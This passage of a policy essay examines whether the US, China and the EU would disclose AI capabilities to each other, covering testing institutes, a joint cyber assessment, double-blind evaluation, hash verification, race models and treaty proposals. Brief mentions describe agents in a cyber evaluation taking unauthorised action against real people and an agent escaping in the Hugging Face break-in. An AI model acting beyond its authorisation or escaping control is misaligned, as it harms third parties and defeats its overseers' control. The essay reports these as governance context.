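Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing in classified environments, with staff from across the government. Such tests can cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

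The public sees much less than the testers do. UK AISI described its trends report, which combined two years of results, as its first public analysis of the trends it had seen. The White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, but the centre continued to test models internally, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August officials finished the voluntary testing framework that the June executive order required, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

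Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Senator Budd, a Republican, argued in a published letter that CAISI's research helps the developers of models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask why officials had blocked the assessments. He also criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings about content manipulation by Chinese AI (Khanna, 2026).

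CAISI later published assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the halt was not complete. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads the government's unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. American officials have a reason to be more open about Chinese models than about American ones, since describing a rival's weaknesses does them little harm.

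Private testers can be limited by their agreements with developers. METR, for example, worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

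### A joint test without China's help

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model. In one test, the model received 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and had to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

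The simulated network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulated network had no defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real attack would probably be harder.

The results were preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is based on the V8 test alone. The institutes also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models. This probably did not distort the comparison much, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

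The American and British governments could learn all this without a declaration from Beijing. Chinese testers cannot easily do the same with the leading American models, because the public versions have their safeguards switched on. Beijing might therefore learn more than Washington from an equal duty to disclose the abilities of released models. This would not apply to models that Chinese developers do not release.

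### What a result gives away

Even the Kimi K3 assessment may have helped Moonshot by showing at which stage its model failed. Every developer could also learn from it that other models could complete the last stage. A result based on unfixed flaws would be much more dangerous, because readers might learn how to break into computers still in use. A detailed biology result could show which steps in making a pathogen each model can help with, and so which model is worth stealing.

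A government could avoid this by announcing only whether a model had crossed a threshold. Such a statement gives a rival almost nothing to check. If the threshold had been a 40-hour time horizon, METR's best estimate would have put GPT-5.6 Sol below it under the usual rule and above it under either of the others.

| What governments exchange | What the recipient can check | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
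| Full results | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Others learn what is possible and perhaps how to do it |
| Pass or fail | Almost nothing | The recipient does not believe it |
| Test methods | Whether both sides measure the same thing | Developers prepare their models for the test |
| Joint testing | The result, for the model provided | Testers learn secrets or steal the model |

Sharing methods is the easiest place to start. The international network of testing institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on best practice, and the American-Chinese exchange that Bessent expected would also involve sharing methods. British minister Liz Kendall said many countries hoped to learn from UK AISI after it tested Anthropic's Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

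Governments can explain how they write and score a test without revealing the questions. Scale AI and CAISSI developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could have either harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Publishing averages like these doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but it lets officials see that the safeguards are weak.

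Scale kept the test data private because models learn to do well on widely available tests. For similar reasons, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent agency, began a voluntary programme in July that tests models on data they have not seen. It started with image analysis, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If the United States gave China its questions, Chinese developers could train on them, and a high score would be weak evidence of capability.

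De Mooy proposes a compromise for the American public. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, while keeping the technical findings secret. A foreign government could compare the number of reviews with the number of models it saw released, but it could not check the results of the reviews.

### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

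Joint testing gives the strongest evidence, but it normally requires either the developer to hand over its model or the testers to hand over their questions. In August 2026, Google tested a way to avoid this with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and several non-profit groups. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the partners ran a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential test questions inside a protected computing environment, which kept the model's weights hidden from the testers and the questions hidden from Google.

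This went further than the earlier pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic, which, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. CAISI has also signed an agreement to study such methods with OpenMined, which developed the software.

The Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust security features supplied by the company whose model they were testing. A friendly government may accept that, but a rival probably would not, because researchers have often found flaws in such features. The approach also works best with a fixed list of questions. Scher and Thiergart note that a thorough evaluation may require testers to train the model further or examine its internal workings, and it is much harder to agree in advance on what those testers may run and see.

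### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart propose that a secure chip calculate a hash (the short fingerprint described in the previous section) of the model's weights and code during the test and again when the model is in use. The chip would sign both hashes, and an inspector could compare them without seeing the model. To connect the model to a declared training run, inspectors could repeat the end of the run and check that it produces weights with the same hash.

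Requiring the released model to match the tested one exactly may be too strict, because developers often change a model between an outside test and its release. A secure record of every change could show that the two versions differ only slightly. But the governments would have to agree on what counts as slight, because even a short round of further training that uses little computation can add a dangerous skill.

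If the model is on sale, outsiders can also repeat the test over the internet. Suppose the model answered 60% of 1,000 questions correctly the first time. Chance alone could easily move the score by three points either way, so a repeat would reveal only fairly large differences. A dishonest developer that recognised the testers' account could also send their questions to the weaker model.

Systems with the same weights can perform differently, so matching weights are not enough to verify a capability report. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another, though a hash of its weights would have been the same both times. A record of the test would need to cover the harness, the tools and the reasoning setting. It would also need to show which safeguards were running, since a developer can switch off a separate filter without changing the weights.

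### Models that outsiders never use

Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that a company uses only internally. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but only those that developers chose to provide. A signed hash can show that a particular model passed a test, but not that the company has no better one.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could sometimes infer a secret model's abilities from its effects on an economy or an army. They think two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect this way. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal an internal model that left no visible effects, if the people who knew about it were willing to talk.

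Armed forces could keep even more secret. An army might take a commercial model that had passed a joint test and train it further on classified data. The published result would not describe the army's version, and only someone with access to both versions could compare their hashes. The European and South Korean laws exempt purely military systems, so developers of those systems would not have to report the new abilities even at home.

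## What would make a major power accept or refuse?

Fear of accidents has moved governments towards disclosure more than anything else, while military secrecy has limited it most. Their decisions also depend on their place in the AI race, commercial secrecy, public opinion, trust in the recipient, and what the other side offers in return. No single factor explains the conduct of the United States, China and the European Union.

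### Leaders and followers

Whether a country is ahead or behind in AI has been a poor guide to its stance on disclosure. A country that is ahead seems to have more to lose than one that is behind, yet the United States was already ahead in 2023, when it ordered its own companies to report large training runs. China is behind, but it does not appear to have asked other countries to declare theirs. It would have to make a declaration in return, and a count of its chips could hurt it whether the number was high or low. The EU is further behind than China and has the strictest disclosure requirement of the three.

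A country's place in the race is therefore a poor predictor of what it demands from its own developers. It probably matters more for what the country will tell a rival, and so does the size of the gap between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft agreement, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

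*The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical paper, examines a pact in which the trailing country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. A close follower would presumably rather race, and a leader has little reason to share discoveries with a distant one. If China is only six months behind, it may be too close to accept such a deal.

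People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. Trump's wish to keep America's lead and China's refusal to slow down suggest that both governments still act on the prisoner's dilemma view, which leaves them little reason to show each other their progress.

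### Accidents and public opinion

If fear of accidents drives disclosure, we would expect governments to act soon after a frightening event and ask for information that would help with the next one. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this pattern. Models that could find serious software flaws led to the American order of June, which provides for testing of cyber capabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, California began revising its incident rules, and American and Chinese officials discussed a system for reporting incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent also wants the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

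Trump and Xi had revived the idea of a dialogue in May, two months before the break-in, so the attack probably influenced what officials talked about more than whether they talked. Fear has also had a narrow effect, since no major power responded to the incidents of 2026 by requiring advance notice of training runs. That may be because notice would have done little to stop an agent that had already escaped.

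Public opinion should push elected governments towards strict rules, but this pressure is neither sufficient nor necessary. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Yet US federal policy remained mostly voluntary throughout 2026. Wiblin expects that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, will take another event at least as shocking as the break-in. China has no competitive national elections but is planning a reporting law anyway.

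These polls concern domestic rules. A voter who wants the government to test American models may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. Surveys of experts don't show what officials would agree to disclose either. For example, the MIRI draft cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

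### Commercial and military secrets

Concern for commercial secrecy should lead companies to resist disclosure, and governments that host important companies to side with them. In practice, it has affected the terms of disclosure more than whether disclosure happens. American executives appear to have helped shorten the proposed review period. France and Germany argued for weaker European rules when they had promising developers to protect, but they eventually accepted binding duties. Anthropic voluntarily published the start date of its next training run. Companies guard their weights and methods much more closely than the basic facts about a run.

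In China, commercial and state secrecy are harder to separate. The export controls proposed in October would protect a company's technology, but they would also let the state decide which foreigners could examine it.

Because AI has military uses, one would expect governments to exempt their armed forces from disclosure, and the record on this point is much more consistent. The EU and South Korea both included such an exemption, and the published American and Chinese texts contain no commitment to share information about military models. Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but with no way to check compliance.

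The United States and Russia let each other count even nuclear warheads, partly because the warheads could stay covered. A major power might accept inspection of a military AI cluster on the same terms, if equipment could confirm the size of a training run without revealing anything about its purpose. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large cluster.

### Trust and exchange

The United States shares more with governments it trusts. American and British institutes have tested unreleased models together, while China remains outside their network. But trust alone does not make disclosure mandatory. The Trump administration objected to the EU's draft Code of Practice even though most EU members are American allies, and US cooperation with Britain is still voluntary.

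Rivals that distrust each other can sometimes make a deal if both benefit. The EU offers foreign developers access to a large market, which helps explain why they answer its questions. The United States and China each gain from incident warnings, but each has reason to give notice of its training runs mainly in exchange for notice of the other's.

The United States could offer China chips in return for more disclosure, but Beijing may want them less than Washington assumes. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 to resume in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. China might accept an offer of faster chips, but those would also help it catch up, which American controls are supposed to prevent.

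### Does disclosure calm a race or speed it up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how knowing a rival's progress could increase the danger. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

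Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. In equilibrium the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, because its rival could then draw level only by taking no precautions. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more could maintain complete safety without being overtaken. Shared knowledge of capabilities is therefore most dangerous when the race is close.

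When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and the weaker team does not win. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
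|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Developers already have some idea of their own capability, so disclosure would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. When enmity is high, disclosure makes the outcome worse or leaves it unchanged. When enmity is lower, it helps if cutting corners matters a lot (µ = 1) and does slight harm if skill matters more (µ = 2).

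The result depends on the strong assumptions that teams choose their precautions once, cannot react later or make an agreement, and are certain to win with even a tiny advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Their parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% if m is 6. They find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, private knowledge becomes safer when m rises above about 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to help a state win, and states that learn they are far apart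 have less reason to compete.

Their historical examples suggest that disclosure can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. An accurate and believable declaration might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and it sped up the American satellite programme.

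These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of secrecy keeping a small gap safe, although South Africa was far behind the superpowers. They assume that a disaster would hurt every state equally, which is plausible for an AI that escapes all control but not for a cyber attack on one country. They also report that earlier work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap raises the risk when rivals are very hostile and lowers it when they are not.

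Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. A lead of a few months has not yet let anyone win outright, but officials who expect AI to start improving itself may think the next such lead will. News of a close rival could then lead them to cut precautions. But rivals can already judge each other's released models fairly well, so mandatory disclosure would reveal the most new information when a developer has something better that it has not released.

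### When rivals can respond

In both of those models, states cannot agree to slow down and then check whether each is keeping its word. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, and each firm can advance its capabilities at a speed of at most 1. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

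In the version with a constant risk of disaster, λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is sustainable and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

Here α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast that profit falls with its rival's progress. The paper uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in one of its illustrations, and with these values the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

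Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. With the same values and the paper's discount rate of 3, the firms can maintain restraint with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time if the risk is 0.6, and up to 0.61 units if the risk is 0.9. Restraint is possible at any delay when the risk is above 1 and at none when it is below 0.5.

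Faster disclosure therefore helps only when leaders think the risk from AI is moderate. If they think AI is fairly safe, seeing a rival's progress will not persuade them to hold back, while if they are frightened enough, they may hold back even when they see little. This fits the events of 2026, in which accidents were important. But the theory assumes that both firms agree on the size of the risk, and the American and Chinese governments may not.

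In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop racing only once and suspect that their rival might never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, making it easier to see a rival stop can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes that temptation, so a modest improvement in transparency could be worse than a large one.

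*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would remove the information governments need to slow down together. Disclosure seems most likely to slow a race when it comes with an agreement about what each side will do with the information. Without one, a government that learns its rival is close may speed up.

### What the main proposals ask for

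The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for the least. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter when it appeared in July 2026, including Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark.

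The open letter by frontier lab employees asks for preparation and does not call for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

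Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on an "IAEA for AI", cited in the first section, proposes combining four institutions. Countries would regulate frontier developers at home, and an international agency would monitor those national systems. A chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without an approved system. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project.

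Under Belfield's plan, smaller countries might accept the agency's checks in return for chips. China would probably see the chip agreement as a permanent version of American export controls, and the allied project as the kind of exclusive group it already opposes. The plan is therefore more promising for other countries than for the rivalry between the United States and China, which matters most.

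*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The United States would have to let an international body pause an American company's development, when even the US government's own testing institute depends on companies' consent.

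The threshold would affect how many developers such a treaty covered. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals to start regulating at thresholds from 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 1e21 FLOP in under 90 seconds, so the lowest threshold would cover a lot of ordinary AI development.

The MIRI draft is the most demanding. It would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24. The developer in the example would reach the 1e24 limit in about 23 hours. The largest Chinese runs, at about 2e25 FLOP, were already twenty times the limit. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other.

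MIRI's paper admits that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist. It also lists the agreement's drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. The paper argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because superintelligence built with current knowledge could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks this unlikely would have little reason to accept them.

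### Which steps would each power accept?

The next table gives judgements based on governments' conduct up to early December 2026. They are not statements by the governments. Each step in the table means sharing information with a rival power or an international body. The EU column leaves out military systems because the EU has no authority over them.

| Step | United States | China | EU | What would have to change |
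|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Accepts now | Accepts now | Would accept now | A definition of an incident, and staff to handle it |
| Notice of runs above a threshold | After a change | After a change | With trusted partners now | Duties to report at home, and equal notice from rivals |
| Chip registry | After a change | After a larger change | Probably now | A chip deal, or a registry that hides where chips came from |
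| Agency with inspectors | Refuses under Trump | After a large change | For civilian sites, if the others joined | Tested equipment and a rule for military sites |
| Cap on training | Refuses | Refuses | Only if the others did | Leaders who fear losing control more than losing the race |

Incident warnings are the easiest disclosures to accept because the U.S. and Chinese governments have both promised them and each gains from receiving them. They may still not work well. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly what would happen after an alert.

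Before the American government could give notice of training runs, it would have to start collecting information about them. The planned Chinese legislation could give Beijing a regular source of this information. The two governments could then begin with very rough notices. In the example, the developer's government might announce, a month after the run ended, that a run above 1e26 FLOP had taken place. A rival would learn of the run too late to time a theft, and would not learn how many chips the developer used. But the notice would also be less useful for preventing an accident.

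A chip registry would probably reveal less about the United States than about China, because outside researchers can already trace much of America's computing power to its owners. China would want protection against Washington using the registry to find smuggled chips. Relaxing export controls would provide that protection, but American politicians in both parties want tighter controls. A neutral body that published only national totals would help less, because even the totals are sensitive.

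Foreign inspectors raise a different problem for each major power. The Trump administration objects to international authority over American companies, so a new president might do more to win US acceptance than better inspection equipment. China says it wants the UN to lead on AI, but it has never had to decide whether to let a UN inspector into a data centre. The EU already gives its own officials broad powers over civilian developers and might extend some of those powers to an international agency, but it would have little reason to do so if the United States and China stayed out.

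### Will major powers ever accept foreign checks?

A major power might never accept mandatory disclosure. If its leaders believe that a small lead in AI could decide a future war, they will want to hide whether they are ahead or behind. Governments are least willing to open military and internal models to inspection, and these are the models that would worry a rival most. Inspectors in a shared data centre might also see unrelated secrets or steal a model.

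Inspections might also provide little reassurance. A site becomes easier to hide as training becomes more efficient, so a country could expose its secrets and still not know whether its rival was cheating. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons on similar grounds. Talks between the United States and China since 2024 have produced no obligation to declare any chips. This argument is strong and probably right about the current leaders, unless something changes their view of the danger.

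A major power that refuses mandatory disclosure now could still accept it later. In the early 1980s, few people would have expected Soviet leaders to let American inspectors watch a missile factory, but they agreed to it in 1987. American chemical companies helped defeat the Geneva Protocol of 1925 in the Senate, yet in 1991 they asked negotiators for wider inspections under a new chemical weapons ban. In both cases, the people making the decision, or their interests, had changed, and negotiators had found a narrower way to check compliance. A requirement to declare chips or the size of a training run could also be fairly narrow, since inspectors would not need to examine the model or know its purpose.

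The case for permanent refusal also assumes that leaders will always fear a rival's victory more than an accident. If they came to believe that neither side could control the winning system, a lead would be worth much less and hiding it would make less sense. Fudenberg and Koh's work supports this by showing that restraint becomes easier to sustain as the shared risk rises. An accident could change leaders' minds quickly, as the Hugging Face break-in changed opinion in California. It could also make them more determined to refuse if one government blamed the other.

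The main weakness of this reply is timing, because leaders may become willing only after an accident, and the equipment for private checks could then take years to build and test. The MIRI paper warns that efficient training, cheaper hardware and AI systems that speed up AI research could make verification harder the longer governments wait. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter offers a partial answer, since governments could build and test the tools together before they agree to use them. This would reveal almost nothing about their own training runs, so both the United States and China could probably accept it now.
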